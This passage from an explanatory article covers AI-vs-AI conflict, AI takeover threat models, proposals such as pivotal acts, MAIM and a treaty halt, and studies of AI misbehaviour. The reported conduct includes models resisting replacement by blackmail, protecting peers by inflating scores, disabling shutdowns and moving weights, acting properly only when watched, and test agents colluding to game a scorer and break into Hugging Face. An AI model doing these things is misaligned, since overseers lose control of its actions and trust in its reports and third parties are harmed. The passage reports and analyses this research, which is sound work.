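Each AI also has to consider what the other believes. If the first suspects that the second puts its chance of being attacked at 10 per cent, it should expect the second to strike, and so should strike first. A false alarm could therefore start a war that neither wants. Human strategists face the same problem, but they usually have longer to check whether an alarm is real, while the AIs may have only a few milliseconds.

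The danger falls quickly as the first striker's advantage shrinks. In the last row, the first striker wins 60 per cent of the time instead of 70, and peace survives until each side thinks an attack is more likely than not. Omohundro expects AIs to have a drive to scatter copies of themselves so that no single attack can destroy them, which would make a surprise attack less effective. An AI that still felt unsafe could add more backups, although a rival might mistake the new sites for preparations to attack.

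The dark forest hypothesis assumes an attack that almost never fails, against a stranger who can't be questioned. Those assumptions support striking first, but two AIs on the same planet would know a good deal about each other and could talk.

### What a bargain could save

The war in the example destroys 30, which the two AIs could keep by agreeing on a division instead. The political scientist James Fearon built an influential account of war on this point in 1995. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* gives the central result that, as long as war causes losses, some range of settlements is better for both sides than fighting, however likely each is to win.

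Without a first-strike advantage, each AI expects 35 from war, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 35. If one would win 90 per cent of the time, it expects 63 from war and the other expects 7. The weaker side could then get between 7 and 37 from a bargain. It does badly, but it survives, while the builder argument implies that it would not.

Fearon asked why wars happen when a better deal always exists. *The puzzle of war*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists private information, commitment problems, irrational leaders and unreasonable preferences among the main answers.

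Private information means that one side knows something about its strength that the other doesn't. Suppose the first AI believes it would win 90 per cent of the time and demands at least 63. The second has found a flaw in the first AI's defences and puts its own chance at 60 per cent, so it demands at least 42. These demands add up to 105, but there is only 100 to divide. The second could prove its strength by revealing the flaw, but then the first would repair it.

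A commitment problem arises when both sides would accept a deal but one can't trust the other to keep it. First-strike advantages cause this problem because an AI will keep to a division only if its share is worth at least as much as a surprise attack. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100, and a war would leave the winner with 70. If the first striker wins 70 per cent of the time, each needs at least 49, so only divisions that give each side between 49 and 51 are safe. At 80 per cent each needs 56, and no division of 100 can give both that much, even though an even split would be better for both than war.

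A bargain can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose two sides are equal today, but one will soon be able to win a war 90 per cent of the time. The declining side can expect 35 from a war now, whereas next year it may have to accept as little as 7. A binding promise of 45 for ever would satisfy both sides. If the rising side cannot make such a promise, the declining side has a motive for preventive war.

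*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the same model to people and an AI with broadly human abilities. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, thinks both causes of war would be worse than usual. People have trouble measuring what an AI can do or interpreting how it works, and the two sides might draw different conclusions from the same facts. An AI's abilities could also jump suddenly, which makes promises harder to believe. The two sides might also lack shared ideas about where to stop, such as the borders and customs that help human enemies limit their wars. Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, capping how fast they improve, making AI systems more like people, and giving AI a role in democratic institutions.

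His argument concerns an AI that people could plausibly fight. A commenter under the online post of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* thought this missed the main danger, because nobody can negotiate with a hurricane or an asteroid. A large gap in power is serious in the model too. If people would certainly be defeated and the machine would lose nothing by killing them, the least they could demand and the most it would offer are both nothing. There is some room for a bargain if the machine would lose something by killing them. In the example where it loses 1 by killing people and 0.75 by watching them, it could let them keep something worth up to 0.25 without losing more than it would by killing them.

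### Promises that machines might keep

People rely on courts, reputations and treaties because they can't read one another's minds, as AIs might be able to. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) starts from the idea that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that humans can't, and use them in any dispute over resources, whether a lawsuit or a negotiation about who settles which part of space.

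One way to do this is to let the other side read the code. Suppose each AI in the 80 per cent case hands its decisions about war to a short program, and each program can read the other. Both AIs install the same rule: "If your program is identical to mine, hold back. Otherwise, attack." Because the programs match, both hold back and each AI gets 50. If one AI swapped in a program that always attacks, the other's program would detect the change and attack too, and each AI would expect only 35. Neither gains by cheating, even though ordinary promises were worthless in this case. Game theorists call such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

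The trick works only if the program an AI shows is the one that controls its weapons. The AI could show an honest program and keep a second army, or a hidden copy of itself, somewhere else. The trick also suits present-day AI systems poorly, because their weights contain no readable rule and a clever rival could hide something in them.

Bostrom went further, suggesting that an AI unable to find partners because nobody trusts it could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify the change. An AI normally has good reason to protect its goals from change, but one that expects to lose a war may prefer keeping some of its goals to losing them all. Omohundro likewise wrote that defeated systems would accept changed goals to avoid destruction.

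Two AIs could also combine their goals in one new system. It could satisfy both sets of goals where they are compatible and, where they conflict, weigh them by what each AI could have expected from a war. A merger solves the commitment problem more thoroughly than a treaty because it leaves no second party to break the agreement. The difficulty is that each AI must first give up its own forces, which the AIs in *AI 2027* handle by replacing themselves in stages.

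Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that AIs in very competitive environments might all end up with nearly the same goals. An AI that changed its goals to become a better bargainer would do better than one that didn't, and the same few changes might help every AI. This conflicts with Bostrom's view that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, because an AI's goals would be influenced by both its intelligence and the other AIs around it.

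Similar goals don't guarantee peace, however. Two AIs that each care most about their own survival have the same goal in one sense, but they could still fight over the last power station. Miller and colleagues also expect the changes to make AIs better at making threats and at both using and resisting blackmail. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100, and each, hoping to get in first, irrevocably commits to fight unless it receives 60. Both commitments are credible and neither AI can back down, so they go to war and expect 35 each.

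In *Creating a Cooperative Future*, the abstract for a talk, Omohundro (2009) described a way for weaker parties to survive without relying on promises. Intelligent machines would make their own structure so complicated that a competitor would waste resources trying to understand them. He called the result "Mutually Assured Distraction". It relies on a widely believed but unproven conjecture in computer science that some problems are much easier to set than to solve. If the conjecture is true, a weak machine could set puzzles that would take a strong one too much computation to be worth solving, and both would be better off leaving each other alone.

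Rearranging itself into a puzzle protects a machine best against an enemy that wants to capture or exploit it, because an enemy that only wants to destroy it can bomb it without solving the puzzle. The idea also offers little to humans, who can't rearrange their bodies this way. They can't publish their source code or verifiably edit their own goals either, so most of the methods that might keep the peace between AIs are unavailable to them. They could still promise not to build a rival and hand over control of the hardware it would need, which the machine can check.

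### How much concern for people would be enough

The argument so far assumes that the machine places no value on human life. Christiano thinks Soares's essay depends mostly on this assumption. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion, so even a tiny preference for or against people would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend much more than that protecting animals they will never see and honouring gods they don't believe in.

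He makes the same point about the threat from people. Even a moderately advanced civilisation, he says, could watch humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources, and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble. If we put those upper limits into the earlier example and treat serious trouble as a loss of 50, watching uses 0.0000000001 and the expected loss from trouble is 0.00000005. An AI that valued human survival at even a billionth of its holdings would therefore spare people, even if killing them took no resources.

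Christiano suggests that an AI might care that much because its preferences could be as messy as human ones, with some regard for the civilisation that made it. It might also suspect that it is in a simulation run by someone who wants to see how it treats the weak before rewarding it. He thinks the probability that a takeover would kill billions of people is closer to 50 per cent than 99.

Soares answered that his essay was about an AI with no concern for people at all, and that many readers don't see why even that AI would kill them. He thinks making an AI care a little, in the right way, is almost as hard as solving alignment completely. An AI that cared about something slightly different might replace humanity with an improved imitation, just as people who love nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. Soares counts replacing humanity this way as killing everyone.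 He allows that an AI might store human minds and sell them to aliens, but he considers such possibilities a poor reason for comfort.

A commenter asked Soares why today's language models, which appear to care about people, weren't evidence against his view. Soares replied that predicting how a caring person sounds is weak evidence of caring. The commenter said that training had gone beyond prediction and made models favour some answers over others. They did not settle the question, which bears directly on how much a future AI would care about people to begin with.

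Other estimates in this debate also fall short of certain extinction. One participant first gave a misaligned AI that had taken over a 50 per cent chance of killing more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance in that case of killing everyone, which makes extinction after a takeover about 33 per cent likely. The participant later lowered the 50 per cent figure to perhaps 20 per cent. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, similarly concludes that a large fraction of people would die but that extinction seems unlikely, and warns that the subject is very speculative. All these figures are personal judgements, and none comes from a tested model.

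Christiano's estimate that sparing people would use a tiny share of an AI's resources applies to an AI that already has the resources of a solar system or more. He is less reassuring about weaker AIs, which might carry out threats to make people back down, or might find that killing people is the only reliable way to stop them from being a threat. A weaker AI also has little to spare. In the example where killing people takes 0.2 per cent of its resources and watching them takes 0.75 per cent, it would let them live only if it valued their survival at more than 0.55 per cent of everything it owns.

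## Proposals for people to stop rival AI projects first

An AI that follows the builder argument has to decide whether to leave people able to build another AI. People who fear misaligned AI face a similar decision about one another's laboratories, and some have concluded that somebody should shut the others down, by force if necessary.

### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky gave the most drastic version of the idea in *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, will kill everyone. He argues that whoever first builds an AGI they can control must use it for a "pivotal act", a task large enough to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is having nanomachines burn all the world's GPUs.

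GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so Yudkowsky expects that five more groups will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading group can. If the leading groups all hold back, they only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. He says building a weak, safe AI wouldn't help either, because it couldn't stop Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later.

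Yudkowsky also thinks no weak AI could carry out the act. Nobody can do it today because the people running the other projects don't want to stop and are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them. An AI that could overcome them would have to be dangerously powerful, and its developers would have to align it on the first try, because a misaligned AI at that level would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky says he doesn't advocate burning the GPUs. He uses it as an example because every real candidate he knows of is politically unmentionable, and he thinks it would take slightly more power than is needed.

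His reasoning is close to the builder argument, with laboratories in place of species. The main difference is that he would destroy the hardware and leave the builders alive, as the AI in "Background gods" does when it deletes competing projects. But in the same essay, he says he would accept an AGI that could do such a task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. That gamble could be reasonable if, as he believes, everyone will otherwise die, but someone who puts that danger at 5 per cent would consider it monstrous.

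Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that if other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he denies that the first group to succeed should therefore destroy the rest. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has an AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they can help regulate the technology.

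Critch also worries about the years before the act. A laboratory that plans a pivotal act needs staff willing to hack competitors or wreck their equipment. Some of those people will leave, and they will know about the plan. Competitors then have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they hurry to finish first and take less care. If the laboratory gets a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone can prepare a defence. As with the two equally matched AIs, even a small chance of being attacked can make striking first the better choice, and rumours about a rival's pivotal act could easily create that much suspicion.

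A commenter named John replied that Critch hadn't shown these problems to be harder than getting all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that John was still judging the act without counting the harm done by intending it. This is a fair point, but John was asking which route is harder, and neither of them had measured that.

Critch's follow-up essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes that many states and companies each do part of the job. His example is an "AI immune system", which would combine a much more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any computer that seems to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any such plan is. Another commenter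 wondered what a system based in the United States would do about a suspected rogue AI in Russia or China. Sharing the work would ease the laboratories' fear of one another, but governments would still have to agree on when to destroy a computer in a country that objects.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to do the stopping. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March, they describe a form of deterrence in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could retaliate devastatingly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer the plan's critics and explain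 the reasoning in more detail:

1. A state with the only superintelligence might invent new weapons fast enough to dominate its rivals, and perhaps to disarm those with nuclear weapons.
2. The rivals can't rely on its promise not to do so.
3. The state might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, including its allies.
4. Rivals can disrupt the project, because data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.
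5. Rivals will therefore disrupt a project that they see as an imminent threat, and a state that expects this has less reason to start one.

They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research without human involvement. This might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

Rivals would start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres or power supplies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists poisoning a rival's model and destroying chip supply chains among the options. It cites precedents such as the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme during the Second World War.

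Nuclear deterrence works differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how valuable victory must be before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of making the attempt. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, a strike with a 50 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least 1,020. If the chance is 10 per cent, the prize must be worth at least 9,100. In a race to AGI, by contrast, the loser couldn't retaliate against a winner that dominated every field, and if the winner lost control of its AI, both sides would be ruined. Waiting is therefore much less safe than in a nuclear standoff.

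MAIM is meant to make a rival's attempt to build superintelligence fail, rather than punish it afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, but most of it would be prevention, because they expect an imminent superintelligence rather than an imminent attack. The original paper's summary uses the more accurate phrase "preventive sabotage".

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney restates the theory as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend that states organise this behaviour and make it more predictable. Someone could accept the forecast and still think following the recommendation would make matters worse.

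Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues doubt that the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so if nothing worse happens, a state with even a 10 per cent chance of evading the saboteurs might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a state would have to spend heavily on defences, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate, after which others could justify harsher measures. This reply makes the deterrent depend more on the most dangerous options.

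The saboteurs also have to notice the project in time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says the theory assumes a level of progress at which outsiders can detect the work and still stop it before it produces an AI smarter than people. David Abecassis, its author, thinks intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. If spies need three weeks to confirm a finding and a government needs another two to decide, an attack would come too late on Abecassis's estimate but in time on Hendrycks and Khoja's. Even with more time, officials would struggle to judge the threat, because they can't count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles.

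Another difficulty is drawing a clear red line. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), point out that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger for retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a huge fleet of AIs building the next generation on their own would be a clear enough trigger, and that ambiguity can deter too. For example, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no one has taken down the US power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas AI can take over research gradually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), think the heavy use of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of the self-reinforcing process that MAIM is supposed to deter.

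Threats could also make the race more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very hard to sabotage covertly or by hacking, only the threat of missile attack would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that others could see as drastic escalation. But lax security also helps criminals and would help an AI like Sable steal its own weights.

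*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for researchers and officials, recommends that the United States decide how it would respond to the theft of model weights or the sabotage of AI infrastructure. It says no government office is yet responsible for adapting deterrence to such threats. If the United States deterred sabotage of its own projects, its rivals would lose the threat that MAIM depends on.

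*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers what the leading country could do to reassure its rivals, who might otherwise risk nuclear war to protect their sovereignty. The leading country could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern its AI models' behaviour, use hardware that rules out certain capabilities, or change who may use the most powerful systems and how. The commitment problem would remain, because rivals would have to believe that a country with a superintelligence wouldn't undo these measures.

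Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would attack a rival's AI programme today. Superintelligence is still theoretical, cyberattacks might not work, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they think a state might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but may leave governments unprepared for a rogue AI.

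### A verified international halt

In a 2023 article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to pause work on the most advanced AI. Member countries would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" in a country that broke the rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a much fuller draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. One of its reasons is the builder argument, that a misaligned AI might kill everyone "to prevent humans from making powerful competing AIs".

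The treaty would ban training any new AI with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations, and could do smaller runs freely. People could keep using existing models. To enforce the limits, governments would locate the world's AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

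The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms reduce the calculation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and its developers could train it in secret. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could keep track of the researchers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

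If a country broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then escalate to disrupting the project in other ways. It might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that their methods worked, and there were strong controls against misuse.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this doesn't exist. A government might cheat in secret, or quickly build a dangerous AI with the chips it was allowed to keep, and new methods might need far less hardware. The inspectors' powers could also help an authoritarian government. But they estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, but without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in a couple of years.

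Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path towards a treaty, because they think wary governments would reject a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations. Scher and colleagues would negotiate the rules first and use force only against those who broke them, so their agreement also depends on a credible threat.

### How these plans compare with the machine's

The table uses the strictest fictional version of the builder argument, in which a machine destroys any species able to build AI.

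| | Fictional machine | Pivotal act | MAIM | International halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The machine | One laboratory | Each rival government | A council led by the US and China |
| What counts as evidence of danger? | The ability to build AI | Other groups' ability to build AGI | Signs that a project is close to superintelligence | Training or research beyond agreed limits |
| Can the target comply and survive? | No | It may survive, but might get no chance to comply | Yes, by stopping | Yes, and it keeps existing AI |
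| When does force come in? | First | First | Early, but physical attack is the last resort | After diplomacy and sanctions |

Of these proposals, the pivotal act is the most like the machine's plan. A single group decides for everybody, and it can count a target as dangerous just for being able to build an AGI. But the group has much better evidence of a threat than the machine does, because the laboratories already exist and some are openly trying to build superintelligence, whereas the machine may attack a species that has never made a computer.

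People also share an interest that the machine and its victims do not. If a misaligned superintelligence would kill its own builders too, stopping it helps the target as well as the attacker, and the two sides might agree to stop together. This applies less to MAIM when one state mainly fears that another will control a perfectly obedient superintelligence, because the builders would then benefit at their rival's expense and have good reason to continue.

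Keeping force as a last resort doesn't guarantee that fewer people would die. Burning GPUs might kill nobody directly, while bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war that killed millions. The international halt reduces this danger by giving a country several chances to comply before anyone attacks it. But a country that refused them all could still force the coalition to choose between going to war and letting the project continue.

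The halt also applies to the countries that enforce it. Its nearest fictional counterpart is the machines' ban on new AIs in *Reign of Steel*, which Tokyo's AI secretly breaks. Scher and colleagues think such cheating is one of the main ways their treaty could fail.

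## What tests and incidents show about AI systems and their rivals

AI companies already replace old models with new ones, run many copies of a model side by side and use one model to grade another, so researchers can observe how today's AIs treat each other. Some models have acted against a planned replacement. But when a task would lead to another AI's shutdown, many have protected that AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, hundreds of them were working together.

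### Models that face replacement

In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, by Alexander Meinke and colleagues. In its tests, some models acted against a planned replacement. 80,000 Hours included the paper in a list of research for viewers of its Sable video. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", in which models with some freedom to act faced replacement by another model. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes models escalating to blackmail and espionage under such threats.

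The models in both studies are old by now, but their situation is close to the successor version of the builder argument. A model facing replacement could resist because it has unfinished work, in which case it would resist an ordinary shutdown just as much. It could also resist because of what that particular successor would do. Only the second kind of resistance is rivalry, so a test for rivalry would have to compare how the model responds to replacement and to shutdown without a successor.

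In research published in March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that the earlier results came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the assigned goal, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Without that language, the risk that a model would scheme or commit sabotage to preserve itself dropped to almost zero. The researchers also noted that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts.

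A common objection to these tests is that the scenes are contrived and the models may just be playing a part. Telling a model that its goal is vital, then letting it discover that a newer model will replace it, sets up a familiar plot. DeepMind's result fits this objection, because leaving out the emphasis on the goal also removes a dramatic cue. But the result fits Omohundro's chess robot equally well, because a robot that resists being unplugged only in order to win would resist less if winning mattered less. A tester could separate these explanations by keeping the goal important and making the scene less dramatic.

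The possibility that the models are playing a part is only partly reassuring, because a model that plays a saboteur can still do damage if it has access to real files.

### Models asked to help shut down another AI

At the end of March 2026, computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz published tests of what they call "peer preservation". Each model worked for a fictional company, where it either graded a second AI or managed files that included the second AI's weights. If the model did its job faithfully, the second AI would be lost. The prompts never asked the model to prevent this. The model only learned about its past interactions with the second AI, either from documents it came across or from the researchers.

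Kahn reports results for seven models from American and Chinese companies, and the later conference abstract, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, adds an eighth. All eight protected another AI at least some of the time. Their methods included inflating its scores, disabling its shutdown and moving its weights to another server. Some models behaved properly only when they thought people were watching.

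The highest rates came from two Gemini models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an AI it had worked well with in 99.7 per cent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro moved another AI's weights in up to 97 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly to do work that would lead to the shutdown, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other AI deserved an appeal. A supervisor can at least see an open refusal and give the job to someone else.

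A machine that followed the builder argument would have had reason to mark accurately, because doing so would have got rid of another AI at no risk and with its employer's approval. The models instead took risks to keep the other AI running, and did so to some degree even when their past dealings with it had gone badly.

Dawn Song, the Berkeley professor who led the research, responds to the objection about prompts by pointing out that her prompts didn't stress the importance of the task. Her team also repeated the weight-moving test in software that companies use to run AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro still often moved the weights.

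This is a good answer to DeepMind's point, but it doesn't rule out role-play, which Song's team lists as a possible explanation. The fictional company is called OpenBrain, like the one in *AI 2027*, and a model that knew that scenario might recognise the name. The team's other suggestions include patterns in the training text and safety training that taught models too broad an idea of harm. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers also raise the possibility of "something resembling AI solidarity".

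One way to test for solidarity is to replace the AI with a person. Song's team had not done this when it published its results. Other researchers later tried it with four models, replacing the AI with a human employee who would be fired. The models protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI, which makes special loyalty to AIs less likely and a general reluctance to harm others more likely. The same researchers confirmed the general direction of the original results in five models, but their rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

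The presence of another AI also made some models more likely to resist shutdown. In the Berkeley and Santa Cruz tests, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in an average of 1 per cent of trials when alone and 31 per cent with another AI present. Yang ran a controlled comparison on four models and found larger jumps, from 1 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. If the other AI made no difference, gaps this large would appear by chance less than once in ten trillion experiments, but a different scenario might not produce the same effect.

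The models' written reasoning suggests that this increase was not a sign of rivalry. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, wrote that if it were gone, the other AI would "lose its partner". The increase alone could be a sign of rivalry, because a model that treated the other AI as a competitor would also have a reason to stay switched on.

These tests are also poorly suited to detecting hostility. The second AI's work was meant to fail, so a model hostile to that AI and a model that just followed instructions would both give it a failing mark. A better test would have the model grade a second AI's work that barely deserved to pass, and count how often the model failed it.

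### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

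OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, which required each agent to break into a piece of test software through a particular flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that between 30 and 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. Agents given one of these tasks didn't know it was impossible, and they started looking for ways to cheat. While looking, some of them found a place where they could leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work in isolation.

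The first request for help appeared on the main message board on 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, including more than 90 per cent of those that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began.

The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found answers that would count as correct, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them too. METR understands that OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

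METR had AI analysts sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining in the busiest hour. Agents could give more than one reason. Of the 100, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 cited an assignment from another agent, and only 21 cited helping other agents or the group. Most therefore stood to gain something for their own tasks by cooperating.

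Other behaviour on the board is harder to explain by self-interest. Agents usually shared discoveries even when this had no clear benefit for their own task, and METR noticed no free-riding. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but give the others useful information. Many of these agents thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they expected to lose little, but some still hesitated. One wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining computing budget, then apparently decided to go ahead because the result would be valuable to many others.

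About ten hours after its first message, the agent that had started the board met something like a successor, a new agent with exactly the same task and a much larger budget. The older agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects and let it take over the research. The new agent was soon directing hundreds of others. Because the two agents had the same task, handing over the work helped to finish it, whereas a model trying to avoid replacement would have had reason to hide its notes.

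Agents broke one another's instructions to wait, and one complained that somebody "reckless or malign" had overwritten shared files. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began adding digital signatures to their messages. The signatures look like precautions against mistakes and impostors rather than part of a campaign by one agent against another.

A few agents also had doubts about the attack, and one called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

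Training may partly explain the cooperation. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, which might have led them to treat messages on the board as legitimate orders. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an internal research model was mainly responsible and the models had reduced safeguards, so agents in ordinary use might behave differently.

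The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators. If models tend to protect other AIs, it might have described the agents' motives as kinder than they were. Such a bias would affect the accounts of altruism more than the counts of messages and participants, which depend less on the model's judgement.

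### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers can use simulated crises to test first strikes, because they can give two models weapons and conflicting goals. For *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a tournament in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. It had 21 games and 329 turns in all. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself.

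On every turn, both sides chose their moves at the same time. Each declared an intention and then chose an action that didn't have to match it. The 30 options ran from surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that it was accidental.

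For each model, the table shows the share of its games in which it reached each of four levels of escalation. Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic weapons for attacks on the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or posturing | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
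| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini's 7 per cent in the last column represents a single game, set up around the fear of a first strike, in which it deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but both times the accident rule had turned an already extreme choice into the most extreme one. The models often threatened and used nuclear weapons, but a model deliberately chose all-out war in only one of the 21 games.

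Eight of the options were ways of giving in, from minor concessions to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

Some of the reasons the models gave resemble the arguments for preventive war. Claude, playing a superpower in decline, defended a sharp escalation by saying that accepting its rival's gains "would trigger cascade effects globally". Like a preventive attacker, it feared further decline, but it escalated late, on the 40th and last possible turn, when it already considered its territorial and military position catastrophic. GPT-5.2's decisions depended more on whether the game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of games without a deadline, but in every game with one. In one game with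 a deadline, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then launched a large nuclear attack, which it described as "controlled" and limited to military targets.

Just before the attack, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of using nuclear weapons, partly because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened. Gemini faced the same problem as the two AIs in the earlier example, which each had to estimate the chance that the other was about to attack. Gemini's estimate was much too low, though it was reasonable given GPT-5.2's record.

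Payne can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of other details in the scenarios, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario. His tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have been more cautious in the same games. He cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, who compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario had a large effect on the models' behavior.

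The nuclear games are also weak evidence about how an AI would treat another AI. The models were playing countries with borders, allies and reputations, in a scenario that supplied the conflict. Launching missiles as the president of an imaginary state shows how a model plays that role, but not that it regards other language models as enemies or would look for a conflict it hadn't been assigned.

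### Why copies are a poor substitute for rivals

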